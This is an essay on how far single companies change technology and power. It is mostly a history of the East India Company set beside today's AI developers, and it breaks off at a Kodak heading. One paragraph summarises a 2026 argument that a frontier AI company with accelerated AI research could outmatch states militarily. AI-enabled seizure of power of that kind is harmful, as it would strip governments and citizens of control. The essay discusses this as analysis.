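# Can a single AI company change the world? Evidence from companies that reshaped technology and society

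## What counts as one company changing the world

Companies have had a part in many large changes in technology and society. The British East India Company, a trading firm, came to govern much of India. Kodak sold cameras to people who knew nothing about chemistry, Ford sold cars to farmers, the Bell System ran most American telephones for most of a century, and Google became the usual way to search the web. Historians and economists disagree about how much credit the companies deserve. Some treat the firm or its founder as the cause. Others argue that conditions such as cheaper materials or a new scientific result would have led another firm to much the same outcome.

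People now disagree about artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. A few companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the best capability of the day. They include OpenAI and Anthropic. If a competitor would do whatever OpenAI does a few weeks later, then joining, funding or restraining OpenAI alone changes little. If the competitor would take years, or if everyone else follows OpenAI's choices, doing so may change a great deal.

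### Pace, direction and power

A company can change the world in at least three ways. It can change the pace of a technology, so that it arrives or spreads earlier or later than it otherwise would have. It can change the technology's direction, so that it takes a different form, serves different uses or comes under different rules. It can also change who holds power, so that somebody (the company, its owners, a government or a group of users) controls something they would not otherwise have controlled. These effects can occur separately. For example, a firm can bring a machine to market a year early without changing its design, and a trading monopoly can put a territory under new rulers without advancing any technology.

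Each effect is a comparison with a counterfactual, that is, with what would have happened had the company not existed or not acted. People often skip the comparison and credit a company with everything it did. For pace the comparison is a subtraction:

pace effect = date without the company − date with the company

Suppose a company launches a new kind of product while a rival has almost the same product in development and would have launched it six months later regardless. The company's direct effect is to make that kind of product available six months earlier, however many million units it sells.

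A company's launch can also affect investment and imitation, and these effects are harder to measure. Suppose a company launches a product six months before a rival would have, and the next generation would take 24 months to develop at the old level of spending. The launch attracts new investment that cuts this to 16 months, so the next generation arrives in month 16. If the rival's launch would not have attracted that investment, the next generation would have arrived in month 30 without the company, so the company's effect has grown from six months to 14. If the rival's launch would have attracted the same investment, the next generation would have arrived in month 22, and the company's effect is still six months. Much of the argument over launches such as Ford's Model T or OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is about which of these two cases is closer to the truth. Crediting a company with the larger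 effect requires evidence that investment rose after its launch and reason to believe that nobody else's launch would have raised it.

A company can also delay a change by withholding an invention or using its patents to hold others back. We can only estimate when the change would have happened without the company. The best evidence comes from records of what rivals had at the time and from places where the company did not operate.

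A company's effect on direction or power can't be reduced to a date. To judge its effect on direction, one can look at how competing designs differed when the company made its choice, and which one survived. To judge its effect on power, one can ask who would otherwise have held the territory, the network or the profits.

### Six tests

Six tests help to turn these comparisons into something that evidence can settle, or at least narrow.

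| Test | Question | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceability | How soon would another company have done the same thing? | Rivals' prototypes, patent filings and budgets from before the launch |
| Lead time | How long do rivals need to match what the company can do? | The gap between its product and the first rival product of equal quality |
| Bottleneck | Does the company control something rivals need, such as a charter, patent, factory, network or supply of chips? | Refusals to sell or license, prices far above cost, failed attempts to work around it |
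| Room for choice | Did the company have workable alternatives? | Internal papers on rejected options; similar firms that chose otherwise and survived |
| Response | Do rivals and governments copy, offset or block what it does? | Imitations, lawsuits, new laws, public money for competitors |
| Persistence | Does the effect outlast the company's lead? | The state of the technology, the law or the market after rivals caught up |

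Lead time is how long rivals take to match a product once they have seen that it works and that people will pay for it. In AI, researchers can measure it by comparing the dates on which different companies' models reach the same score. Replaceability depends on what rivals would have done without having seen the product succeed. A competitor that copies a product in three months might have needed three years to think of it, or might never have risked funding it. A short lead therefore does not prove that the leader made little difference to the pace of progress, though it does limit how long the leader can dictate terms.

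A company that controls a bottleneck can extend its lead well beyond what skill alone would give, but its control also invites governments and competitors to respond. The US government has often weakened this control through consent decrees, which are court-approved settlements in which a company accepts limits on its conduct, usually without admitting wrongdoing. Competitors can weaken it without going to court. For example, an AI developer can publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and so give its rivals' customers an alternative to paying for access. Because nobody can recall the downloaded copies, a single release may also score high on persistence, even if the developer soon falls behind.

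The test people most often forget is whether the company had a real choice. A company may do something first only because otherwise its investors would have replaced the managers or a competitor would have taken the market. In that case, the decision reflects the competition more than the company. Firms with large profits and few rivals have more room to choose, and they are often under the least pressure to hurry.

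### Why a rival is often close behind

Replaceability is often high because several people often make the same invention independently at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such inventions in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, proposing that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that a discovery with only one discoverer is the exception that needs explaining (passage reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

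In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), the law professor Mark Lemley applies the argument to commercial technology and gives several reasons why inventors converge. Many respond to the same consumer demand. A sudden change in supply, such as much cheaper batteries, makes a whole set of devices practical at once. Most inventions are small steps, so people who have reached the same point tend to take the next step at about the same time. Physics and chemistry allow only so many solutions, and inventors with the same knowledge will find the same ones. Lemley also reports that between 90 and 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits target independent inventors rather than copiers.

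Historians of particular inventions have objected. John Howells and Ron Katznelson, in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011), argue that Lemley gets the facts wrong on Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt's steam engine, Fleming's penicillin and the Selden automobile patent, which Ford fought. Lemley (2011), in *Lemley Responds*, stood by his account and complained of personal attacks. The general pattern would hold even if he were wrong about all five cases, since others had documented it long before him. But the dispute matters to anyone using one of those inventions as proof about one company.

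The lists have a more serious problem. They show only that simultaneous invention can happen, as the economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, and measuring how common it is requires a count over a whole field. Such a count is nearly possible in structural biology, because researchers who work out the shape of a protein deposit the result in a shared databank before they publish. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found there that separate teams had independently solved the same protein in 2.9 per cent of cases. A 1966 survey of scientists points to a similar rate, around 2.5 per cent per project. The rate looks far lower among American patents. The patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented first between 1998 and 2014, against some 6.3 million patents, or about 0.02 per cent.

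Clancy then works out what such rates imply. If each year there is a chance *p* that someone else makes the discovery, the chance that nobody makes it in 20 years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. At 2 or 3 per cent a year, that is 54 to 67 per cent. The average wait for the next discoverer, which is the first discoverer's pace effect, would be 1/*p* years, or about 33 to 50 years. At these rates, almost every inventor would be close to irreplaceable.

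Those figures apply to the average idea, which is not important. Far more people chase discoveries that look valuable in advance. In the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years falls to 12 per cent and the average wait falls to ten years. Clancy chose 10 per cent for illustration and assumes the chance stays constant over time, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. When several rich companies openly pursue the same product, the yearly chance must be a good deal higher, with waits of months or a few years.

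Li, Lin and Wu (2025) analyze more than 40 million journal articles in *Is Science Inevitable?* and reach a conclusion closer to Merton's. They count papers as multiple discoveries when each independently displaces the same earlier work in later citations. That standard is looser than requiring two teams to solve the same protein, which probably explains part of the difference. They also find that a few discoveries have very many independent versions, which fits the idea that researchers concentrate on what looks promising.

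A company that wins a crowded race is much more replaceable than one that spends years on something its competitors think worthless. Clancy says that the ideas at real risk of going undiscovered are those whose importance nobody could see beforehand. Who develops a technology also affects its details more than its main lines. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation and developed different specialities, some of which surprised the other side decades later. A company that builds something several others would have built may therefore have little effect on how soon it arrives, but it is still responsible for the particular version it builds.

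*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) qualifies the idea that discoveries are inevitable in two ways that also apply to business. First, a discovery is inevitable only if enough capable people are working on it, and nobody knows how many is enough, so funders who cut the number to avoid duplication may miss the discovery. Merton also thought that a scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists, each of whom would eventually have made some of the same discoveries. A company that gathers an unusual share of the talent in its field may be similar. But if that company disappeared, most of its engineers and its investors' money would go elsewhere, which makes a company more replaceable than a genius.

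Companies also do more than invent. Lemley notes that first inventors tend to be poor at bringing their inventions to market, and that some delay others by enforcing their patents. He says the Wright brothers held back better aircraft for over a decade with lawsuits. He also cites evidence that Watt's patent drove competitors towards the high-pressure engine, which made steam practical. If so, Watt's company changed the direction of steam power by provoking a response it did not want. Knowing who first had the idea doesn't settle either case, so the replaceability test has to apply to whatever the company actually did, whether that was inventing, manufacturing cheaply or suing.

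### How a short lead can leave a lasting mark

Even if a company is replaceable and beats its rival by only six months, its choices may last for decades because of what economists call path dependence. Under path dependence, the outcome depends on the order of early events, some of them minor, as well as on the merits of the options.

The economic historian Paul David made the standard case in 1985 with the QWERTY keyboard, the layout Remington sold on its typewriters from the 1870s. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Retraining was also expensive, so QWERTY persisted long after the mechanical reasons for it had gone. David argued that the world was stuck with the wrong keyboard, citing US Navy experiments in which August Dvorak's rival layout from the 1930s repaid the cost of retraining within ten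 days.

W. Brian Arthur, an economist, gave the mechanism a mathematical form in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Some users prefer A and some prefer B, but both technologies have increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. To put invented numbers on this, let a user who prefers B value it at 10 and A at 8, and let every earlier adopter add 0.1 to the value of that technology. With *n*_A and *n*_B earlier adopters, this user will choose A when

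8 + 0.1*n*_A > 10 + 0.1*n*_B, that is, when *n*_A − *n*_B > 20

Once technology A has over 20 more users than technology B, every later user chooses A, even those who would otherwise prefer B. Arthur showed that under increasing returns, one technology eventually takes the whole market, but no one can predict which, and the winner may not be the better one in the long run. Under constant returns, the two technologies keep sharing the market.

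If ten users arrive each month and a company is alone on the market for six months, it has 60 users before its rival has any, three times the margin it needs. The company speeds up the technology by six months and changes its direction permanently. The permanent effect depends entirely on increasing returns. Without the 0.1, users who prefer B would choose it the day it went on sale.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that QWERTY had kept out a better keyboard, and they reexamined the evidence in 1990. They found the Navy experiments badly designed and noted that Dvorak may have been involved in them. They preferred a 1956 test for the US General Services Administration, in which typists who retrained on the Dvorak layout did no better than QWERTY typists who received the same extra practice. Typewriter makers had also competed hard in the 1880s and 1890s, selling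 many layouts, so QWERTY had beaten real alternatives.

In later work, Liebowitz and Margolis separated three claims about path dependence. The first is that early events may lock in an outcome as good as any other, such as which side of the road a country drives on. The second is that they may lock in an outcome people later regret, though the choice was sensible given what anyone knew at the time. The third is that they may lock in an outcome worse than a known alternative that was available at acceptable cost. Only the third is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis thought it rare because the owner of the better technology could profit by subsidising the switch.

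Liebowitz and Margolis's reply is strong on the keyboard, but it does much less to weaken the idea that one company can set a direction, because QWERTY persisted whether or not Dvorak's layout was better. A company set a direction if another workable option existed and the company's choice outlived its lead. Showing that the choice made the world worse requires the evidence that Liebowitz and Margolis found missing. Their point about subsidies does bear on persistence, since a rival with enough money can sometimes subsidize a switch away from another firm's standard.

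### What data on founders can settle

Keyboards and steam engines are single cases, and people choose cases that suit their argument. Data on thousands of firms avoid that problem. *Transformative and Subsistence Entrepreneurs* (Akcigit, Alp and colleagues, 2025) uses Danish administrative records for 2001 to 2013, which link founders to their schooling, test scores, parents and employees. It counts founders as transformative if they hire at least one research and development (R&D) worker, meaning someone in an occupation where at least 1 per cent of people ever file a patent. Only 17 per cent of founders do this. The share is 4 per cent among founders in the bottom tenth of the population by IQ score and 33 per cent among those in the top tenth.

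Firms started by transformative founders begin about twice as large as other new firms and grow faster. They account for 13 per cent of the jobs in brand-new firms and 34 per cent of the jobs in firms that have reached the age of ten. *Which Entrepreneurs Boost Productivity?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), a summary by the same economists, reports that jobs at these firms grow by 16 per cent a year, against 8 per cent at other firms, and that their revenue after ten years is seven times its starting level, against 2.5 times.

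A small minority of founders accounts for a large share of growth among new firms, but this doesn't establish that any company is irreplaceable. The figures are group averages, and part of the gap may arise because firms that are doing well have more reason to hire researchers. More importantly, one firm can grow at another's expense. In the economic model that Akcigit and colleagues fit to the data, a firm that innovates improves a product by 25 per cent and takes it over from the firm that had it before. The economy gains only the improvement, while the innovating firm gains the whole product line, so its size overstates what it added. We also can't tell from the data whether another firm would have made the same improvement a year later.

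Akcigit and colleagues run a counterfactual for founders as a class. When they remove the financial barriers that keep poorer students out of higher education, growth in their model rises by 11.1 per cent. It rises by only 6.6 per cent if the number of founders of each type is held fixed, so about 40 per cent of the gain depends on having more founders who hire researchers. An economy with few such founders would be noticeably poorer. However, the model assumes that every transformative founder has the same capacity to innovate and that chance decides who gets the opportunity to start a firm. Because this makes these founders interchangeable, the model cannot show whether a particular company, such as Ford or OpenAI, had an effect that another would not have had.

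## The East India Company: a trading firm that became a government

The histories of single companies can show more than such data, and the East India Company's is the most extreme. London merchants founded it in 1600 to buy spices, and two centuries later it taxed, judged and policed much of India. Its main effect was on power, but it also affected technology indirectly, because the Indian cloth it sold in Britain helped create the market for which British inventors built spinning machines.

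### How each power paid for the next

On 31 December 1600 Elizabeth I granted some two hundred merchants a charter that gave them a legal monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Writers disagree about what else it allowed. In a 2025 essay that the blog (Roughly) Daily reproduces at length, the political scientist Allison Stanger says that the company could open trading posts, negotiate with local rulers and defend its commerce, and "nothing more". William Dalrymple, a historian who has written four books on the company, says in a *New York Times* essay of August 2026, reprinted by DT Next, that the charter let it found colonies and wage war from the start. The company's captains used violence from the first voyage in 1601, but it gained the explicit right to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers only in Charles II's charter of 1661, and the right to mint coins about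 15 years after that.

Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the East India Company was a government well before the 1750s, when it is usually said to have become one. By the 1680s it ran courts, raised taxes and kept soldiers in its settlements at Madras and Bombay, and its directors thought of themselves as rulers there. In Stern's view, the later conquests changed the scale of its government more than its nature.

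For its first 150 years, however, the company was weak. The Dutch East India Company, which had raised roughly eight times as much capital, drove it out of most of the spice trade, so it turned to Indian textiles. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb, lost, and had to pay a fine and ask for pardon. At home it depended on politicians, who could sell its monopoly to somebody else. In 1693 members of Parliament discovered that it had been buying influence with its own shares, and in 1698 Parliament chartered a rival company that had offered the government a loan of £2 million. The two companies merged about ten years later.

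Trade was also costly because Indians wanted little that England made, so the company had to ship out silver every year to pay for most of its cloth. The conquest of Bengal solved this problem. In 1756 Siraj ud-Daula, the nawab who ruled Bengal in the Mughal emperor's name, captured the company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a company officer, retook it with the help of the Royal Navy. He then conspired with the nawab's commander, Mir Jafar, and with the Jagat Seths, the richest bankers in Bengal, to replace the nawab. At Plassey in June 1757 Clive's force of about 3,000 men beat an army many times larger, most of which Mir Jafar kept out of the fighting. Mir Jafar became nawab and paid heavily for it. A committee of the House of Commons later counted more than £2 million in presents to company officers between 1757 and 1765.

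After a second victory, at Buxar in 1764, the emperor granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Stanger puts the population of these territories at roughly 20 million. Clive wrote to the directors with an estimate of what the grant was worth, in lakhs (hundreds of thousands) of rupees:

250 (taxes) − 60 (army and administration) − 42 (the nawab's allowance) − 26 (the emperor's tribute) = 122

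He converted the remainder to about £1.65 million a year. The company could now buy Bengal's cloth with Bengal's own taxes, and it largely stopped sending silver there. Dalrymple says this reversed a flow of bullion from west to east that had lasted since Roman times.

Clive's estimate proved far too hopeful, chiefly because the army cost much more than he allowed for. But soldiers also brought in revenue. Under subsidiary alliances, an Indian ruler paid for company troops stationed in his territory and gave up land if he couldn't keep up the payments. The ruler of Awadh, north-west of Bengal, lost about half his territory this way in 1801. Bengal's taxes, and loans from Indian bankers who trusted those taxes as security, financed the defeat of Mysore in 1799 and the capture of Delhi from the Marathas in 1803.

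### Famine and opium

The people of Bengal suffered the consequences almost at once. The rains failed in 1768 and 1769, and famine followed. Warren Hastings, who took charge of Bengal in 1772, thought that a third of the population had died, which is the source of the usual figure of ten million. Rajat Datta, working from local records, argued for a much lower toll of around 1.2 million. The two differ mainly over how far the whole province suffered like its worst districts, and no census exists to settle it.

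The company did not cause the drought, but it bears clear responsibility for the taxes it collected afterward. Net collections were about 15.3 million rupees in 1768–69, before the famine, and 15.7 million in 1771–72, so the company took slightly more from the survivors than it had from the whole population. Hastings told the directors that collections had held up because the company had "violently kept [them] up" to their former level. Earlier rulers had often remitted taxes after a bad harvest, so the company's tax policy did make a difference.

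Opium gave the company a way to pay for Chinese tea. Britain was buying more and more of it, and China would otherwise have sold it only for silver. In 1773 Hastings took control of Bengal's opium for the company. The Chinese government had banned the drug, so after a failed attempt to ship it directly, the company auctioned it in Calcutta to private traders, who smuggled it into China. The traders gave their silver to the company's office in Canton for bills payable in London, and the company spent the silver on tea. Opium exports to China grew from roughly 4,000 chests a year around 1800 to about 40,000 by the late 1830s. Britain went to war in 1839 after China tried to stop the trade, and company troops were part of its forces.

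The opium trade also continued after the Crown took over the government of India from the company. Dalrymple reports that it brought in roughly a sixth of British India's revenue in the 1860s. Officials who answered to Parliament kept the trade going because the budget depended on it.

### Which figures to trust

Writers who compare the company with modern firms often give conflicting figures for its size. Dalrymple puts its army at about 200,000 men in 1803, roughly twice the size of the British Army. Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda gives an undated figure of 260,000, also about twice the size of Britain's, in a column The Star reprinted in July 2026 as *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*. Both figures can be right only if they describe different years. Barbara and Thomas Metcalf's *A Concise History of India* gives about 155,000 for 1805, while on the eve of the rebellion of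 1857 the company had well over 200,000 Indian soldiers. Mukunda's figure therefore fits the army's last decades better than the years of conquest, for which 150,000 to 200,000 is a safer range. The comparison with Britain also depends on the year, because the British Army passed 200,000 men late in the war against Napoleon.

Estimates of the company's ties to Parliament measure different things. Mukunda says that nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held the company's stock or were paid by it in the 1770s. This is close to the share usually cited from Huw Bowen's study of the company's stock ledgers from around 1770. Dalrymple says that around 40 per cent of members were shareholders and that one in 20 sat on the company's board. The board figure can't describe a single moment, because one in 20 of the 558 members would be 28 people and the board had 24 seats. It must count everyone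 who sat on the board at some point in their career, and the 40 per cent may cover a similar period. A quarter is the better figure for the Parliament that first had to decide what to do about Bengal.

The largest discrepancy is over trade. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, writes that the company "controlled half of global trade" in the early nineteenth century, citing three books without page numbers. Many others repeat the claim, but it can't be true. Britain as a whole did not conduct half of the world's trade, and most of Britain's own trade was with Europe and the Americas, where the company did not trade. Dalrymple more modestly credits the company with about three-quarters of the tonnage shipped between Europe and Asia in the 1820s. Even that figure probably covers British shipping as a whole, because Parliament had opened the trade with India to other British merchants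 in 1813.

### Indian cloth and British spinning machines

The company's effect on technology began with a change in what people in Britain wore. Indian dyers could dye cotton in bright colours that survived washing, which European dyers had not mastered. K. N. Chaudhuri's tables of the company's trade show that its textile imports rose from about a quarter of a million pieces in 1664 to more than one and a half million in 1684. English wool and silk weavers lost customers, and in 1697 a crowd of them attacked the company's headquarters.

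Parliament sided with the weavers. An act of 1700 banned the wearing of printed and dyed cottons from Asia but still allowed plain white calico, so London printers bought that and printed it themselves. After more riots in 1719, a second act in 1721 banned most printed calicoes, including those printed in England. It made two exceptions that turned out to be important, letting the company import printed cloth to sell abroad and letting Lancashire manufacturers keep selling fustian, a cloth with linen threads running lengthwise and cotton threads across. The Lancashire manufacturers now had a home market protected from Indian prints, but in Africa and the Americas they had to compete with Indian cloth directly.

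Lancashire's cloth makers relied on English hand spinners, whose cotton yarn was expensive because of English wages and too weak for the lengthwise threads in cloth. Three machines dealt with these problems. They were James Hargreaves's spinning jenny of the 1760s, Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, which made yarn strong enough to replace the linen used for those threads, and Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779. At Arkwright's request, Parliament legalised British all-cotton prints in 1774.

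The economic historians Stephen Broadberry and Bishnupriya Gupta explain in a 2009 article why the machines appeared in Britain. In the early eighteenth century British wages were more than four times as high as Indian wages, so British producers could compete only by using much less labour. Stanley Chapman's estimates of the hours needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton show what this meant: over 50,000 for an Indian hand spinner and about 2,000 on Crompton's first mules. If the Indian wage is 1 and the British wage is 4, the labour costs are

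India by hand: 1 × 50,000 = 50,000
Britain by hand: 4 × 50,000 = 200,000
Britain by mule: 4 × 2,000 = 8,000

This leaves out the cost of machines and of raw cotton, which was more expensive in Britain. Broadberry and Gupta find that rising cotton prices delayed Britain's complete advantage over India until after the Napoleonic Wars, about fifty years after the first machines.

Robert Allen made a similar case for the jenny alone. He calculated that buying one would have returned 38 per cent a year in Britain and 2.5 per cent in France, and would have lost money in India. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have since disputed his premise of high wages, finding that women who spun by hand in Britain earned very little. If they are right, manufacturers may have wanted machines to get more and better thread rather than to save on wages. Under either explanation, Indian cloth could still have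 played a part, because it set the price and quality that British makers had to match.

The company deserves less credit than this sequence suggests. Portuguese and Dutch ships also brought Indian cottons to Europe, and English shoppers would have bought them through Amsterdam if London had not sold them. Imports alone were also not enough. The Dutch imported Indian cottons freely and paid wages about as high as England's, but didn't invent the machines. France banned the cottons from 1686 to 1759 and paid lower wages, and it copied English machines. Britain had both a ban and high wages, but it also had large Atlantic markets and many skilled clockmakers and metalworkers. Three countries are too few to show which of these mattered most.

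The company wanted to go on selling Indian prints and lobbied against the bans. Like Watt's patent, its success changed the direction of a technology by provoking a response the company had tried to prevent.

Dalrymple also credits plunder from India with helping to power Britain into the Industrial Revolution, but there is little sign that the spinning machines depended on it. Hargreaves and Arkwright worked in the years just after Plassey, but early spinning machinery was cheap, and local partners usually paid for it. Patrick O'Brien estimated in 1982 that profits from all of Britain's trade with Asia, Africa and the Americas could have financed about 15 per cent of its investment in the period, and India supplied only part of those profits. The plunder did make some British families and the state's creditors richer.

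### Whether the Dutch or the French would have done the same

The East India Company was easy to replace in trade but harder to replace in conquest. The Dutch company controlled about 72 per cent of the shipping around the Cape in the 1710s, by Dalrymple's figure, and had been the larger business for a century. England alone could also have supplied a substitute, as the merchants of the 1698 company show.

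The French East India Company had also provided a model for conquest by a company before Plassey. In 1746, near Madras, a few hundred of its soldiers, many of them Indians drilled in the European manner, beat a much larger army belonging to the ruler of the Carnatic. Joseph-François Dupleix, the company's governor, then began lending troops to rival claimants for Indian thrones. By 1753 his officers had secured the taxes of several coastal districts to pay those troops, 12 years before Clive secured the taxes of Bengal. Clive gained his early military experience fighting these forces. The French record suggests that without the British company, some other European company would have been funding itself from Indian taxes after only a short delay, perhaps a decade.

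The French company's directors recalled Dupleix in 1754 because his wars cost too much, and by 1761 its main settlement, Pondicherry, had fallen. The Dutch sent a force to Bengal in 1759, and Clive defeated it. The British company won these contests partly through its own skill and Bengal's money, and partly because the Royal Navy could cut off its enemies by sea. Without the company, the most likely British ruler of Bengal was therefore the British government. Clive proposed this to the minister William Pitt in 1759, writing that so large a territory might be too much for a mercantile company, but Pitt did not take it up. The other serious candidates were Indian states such as the Maratha confederacy or Mysore, and dividing the subcontinent among them would have been a much bigger change than rule by a different European power.

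The company also had more choice about its expansion than the phrase "conquest of India" implies, but its officers in India made the choices rather than the directors nominally in charge. For much of the eighteenth century the head office in London had as few as 35 staff, and a letter took about six months to reach Calcutta. The directors usually opposed wars because wars threatened the dividend, but the officers fought them anyway, often with large private fortunes at stake. The directors recalled the governor-general Richard Wellesley in 1805, but kept the territory he had conquered and the debts that went with it.

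### How Parliament took control

After 1757 power shifted to the company quickly, and many people in Britain noticed. Stanger writes that the shift was so gradual that few contemporaries noticed, which may be true of the seventeenth century. Parliament opened an inquiry within two years of the grant of the *diwani*, and in 1767 it made the company pay the government £400,000 a year. By 1772 the company had raised its dividend to 12.5 per cent on the strength of its tax revenue, but the famine and the cost of its army had used up that revenue, and it could not pay its debts. It asked the government for a loan, and ministers used the request to impose terms.

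| Year | What Parliament did | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent it £1.4 million, limited its dividend, and created a governor-general, a council and a supreme court in Bengal | Its monopoly, army and taxes |
| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control, made up of ministers, with authority over its political and military affairs | Its trade and the right to appoint officials |
| 1813 | Opened trade with India to other British merchants | The tea trade and all trade with China |
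| 1833 | Ended its remaining trade | The administration of India, and a dividend of 10.5 per cent paid from Indian taxes |
| 1858 | Transferred its territory and army to the Crown | A legal existence until 1874 |

The whole process took 101 years from Plassey and 85 years from the first act. But ministers could overrule the directors on anything political from 1784, 27 years after Plassey, and that date matters more for judging whether a state can control a company. The trial of Warren Hastings, with which Dalrymple opens his essay, shows how weak the state's other means of control were. The Commons impeached Hastings for his conduct in India, the Lords began hearing the case in 1788, and they acquitted him in 1795.

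Parliament was slow to rein in the company for several reasons. Many members owned its stock. The company lent the government money, and the duty on its tea brought in about a tenth of the state's revenue by the early nineteenth century. In 1783 a stronger bill than the one that passed the next year failed largely because its opponents feared that whoever controlled the company's well-paid posts would control Parliament. By 1813 the company's opponents were rich too, and Lancashire cotton manufacturers and port merchants campaigned to end its monopoly. The cotton industry, which had grown while protected by a ban on the company's cloth, was soon selling its own cloth in India.

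Parliament declared in the act of 1784 that schemes of conquest in India were contrary to the nation's wishes. But most of the conquests, including Mysore, the Maratha territories and the Punjab, came afterwards, under the Board of Control in London. British rule lasted until 1947, nearly ninety years after the company stopped governing India. The company's effect on power therefore scores as high on persistence as any in business history.

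The British and Dutch states each took over their East India company after a disaster had exhausted its money or its political support. The Dutch company was bankrupt when the state took it over in the 1790s, and the British takeover followed the Indian rebellion of 1857. These cases might suggest that any company that grows into a government will end as part of the state.

### The comparisons with AI companies

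Three writers have recently compared the company with today's technology firms, each to make a different argument. Stanger argues that power grows as each gain in efficiency becomes the justification for the next transfer of authority. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard research centre where she holds a post, summarised her essay in *AI Raj* (2025) as a claim that technology firms are repeating colonisation at a faster pace. Her main example was the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting office in the US government, whose staff began with access to payment systems and within weeks could reportedly alter government databases.

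In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) extends this to the leading AI developers. One firm trains the model, owns the computers it runs on, and can change the rules for using it at any time. Users can't take their history to a competitor. She thinks these firms are taking on public functions, as the East India Company did in Bengal, and colonising humanity's stock of knowledge. The resemblance is weakest in how the power was acquired. The company became a government by force and by a grant from an emperor it had defeated, and none of Stanger's examples involves anything like that.

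Dalrymple is more concerned with size and strategic control. He notes that investors value the chip maker Nvidia at over $5 trillion, roughly Germany's annual output, and that SpaceX's share of everything launched into orbit rose from below 10 per cent in 2014 to about three-quarters in 2025. SpaceX's Starlink satellites carried Ukraine's military communications after Russian strikes in 2022. He adds that technology firms spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. The comparison with Germany is misleading, since a company's market value reflects all the future profits investors expect, while a country's output is what it produces in one year. Launches and satellites are better evidence because rivals and governments need them and can't quickly get them elsewhere. But most of his examples concern SpaceX and the older technology giants rather than companies that develop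 AI.

He ends on a fairly hopeful note, according to Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*, concluding that "states can master corporations" and that governments still have the instruments to do so but lack the nerve to use them. He also notes that in June 2025 the US Army commissioned technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer, as lieutenant colonels in the reserve.

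Mukunda writes about the political influence of AI companies. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind attended the 2026 G7 summit, where he says the leaders treated them like peers. He adds that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on a single Democratic primary in New York. The winner had sponsored the state AI safety bill that the industry opposed, and AI firms and their executives had backed different candidates. Mukunda still argues that politicians now know the risk of opposing the industry. He may be right, but the East India Company had its own shareholders in the Commons, and no rival firm funded its opponents.

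In February 2026 Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, drew a looser parallel. He called big technology firms "bigger than most sovereign nations" and said the East India Company was the way to think about them, as Mint's *Sridhar Vembu doubles down on East India Company comparison for Big Tech* reported. One reader objected that the East India Company took wealth from others, while technology firms create it. Both kinds of company have done some of each, but they do get their money differently.

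### No territory, no army, no chartered monopoly

Territory gave the company an income that did not depend on pleasing anyone. A Bengali farmer who thought the company governed badly still had to pay tax, even in a famine. An AI company has to persuade customers and investors every year, and a customer who dislikes one model can usually switch to another. The Korea Times' *The tech brotherhood wants sovereignty* (2026) makes the best counterargument. It accepts that states have always rested on control of territory, but argues that firms which own data, satellites and undersea cables can govern people without it, since those people have little chance to leave or to vote. Stanger's complaint about untransferable histories is a concrete example of this argument, but difficulty in switching is a much weaker constraint than being unable to refuse a tax.

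AI companies' lack of an army matters because the East India Company used force to turn a commercial quarrel into control of a province. Mukunda and Dalrymple both acknowledge this difference but qualify it, Mukunda by citing OpenAI's Pentagon contract and its work with the drone-defence firm Anduril. Supplying an army is different from commanding one, though a supplier can still refuse. When Anthropic would not lift its limits on military use of its models, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* asked whether a state is truly sovereign if a private firm can constrain its use of a decisive weapon. An essay on the legal site Lawfare that also cites the East India Company finds that governments are pushing back against such firms and treating them as geopolitical rivals. At its height, the East India Company could fight local rulers and win, while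 today's AI firms are subject to the laws and police of the world's most powerful states.

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this might change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, but if AI systems began to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months would become a very large gap in capability. The leading company might then hold systems that nobody else could defend against. Police and armed forces would have to rely on that company, or it could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons. Cotra's argument depends on a fast acceleration, and nobody has shown that one is coming. If it did come, an AI company could have military power, as the East India Company did, without recruiting soldiers.

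The third difference is the company's monopoly. *Megacorporations*, a chapter that treats the company as the clear historical example of a megacorporation, separates legal monopolies, which a state creates and protects, from those that arise through control of supplies, better technology or network effects. The company had a legal monopoly, and the navy and courts kept competitors away. No AI developer has anything similar. Mukunda agrees that none monopolises AI yet, though he thinks investors' valuations make sense only if one eventually does.

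Without a charter, AI companies also avoid periodic renewal. From 1793 Parliament renewed the East India Company's charter for 20 years at a time, so its critics knew in advance when ministers would have to reopen the terms, and they used the renewals of 1813 and 1833 to take away its trade. Because an AI company's right to do business doesn't expire, a government that wants different terms has to decide when to raise the issue, usually while the company is growing and many voters like its products.

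## Kodak: mass photography and the late turn to digital

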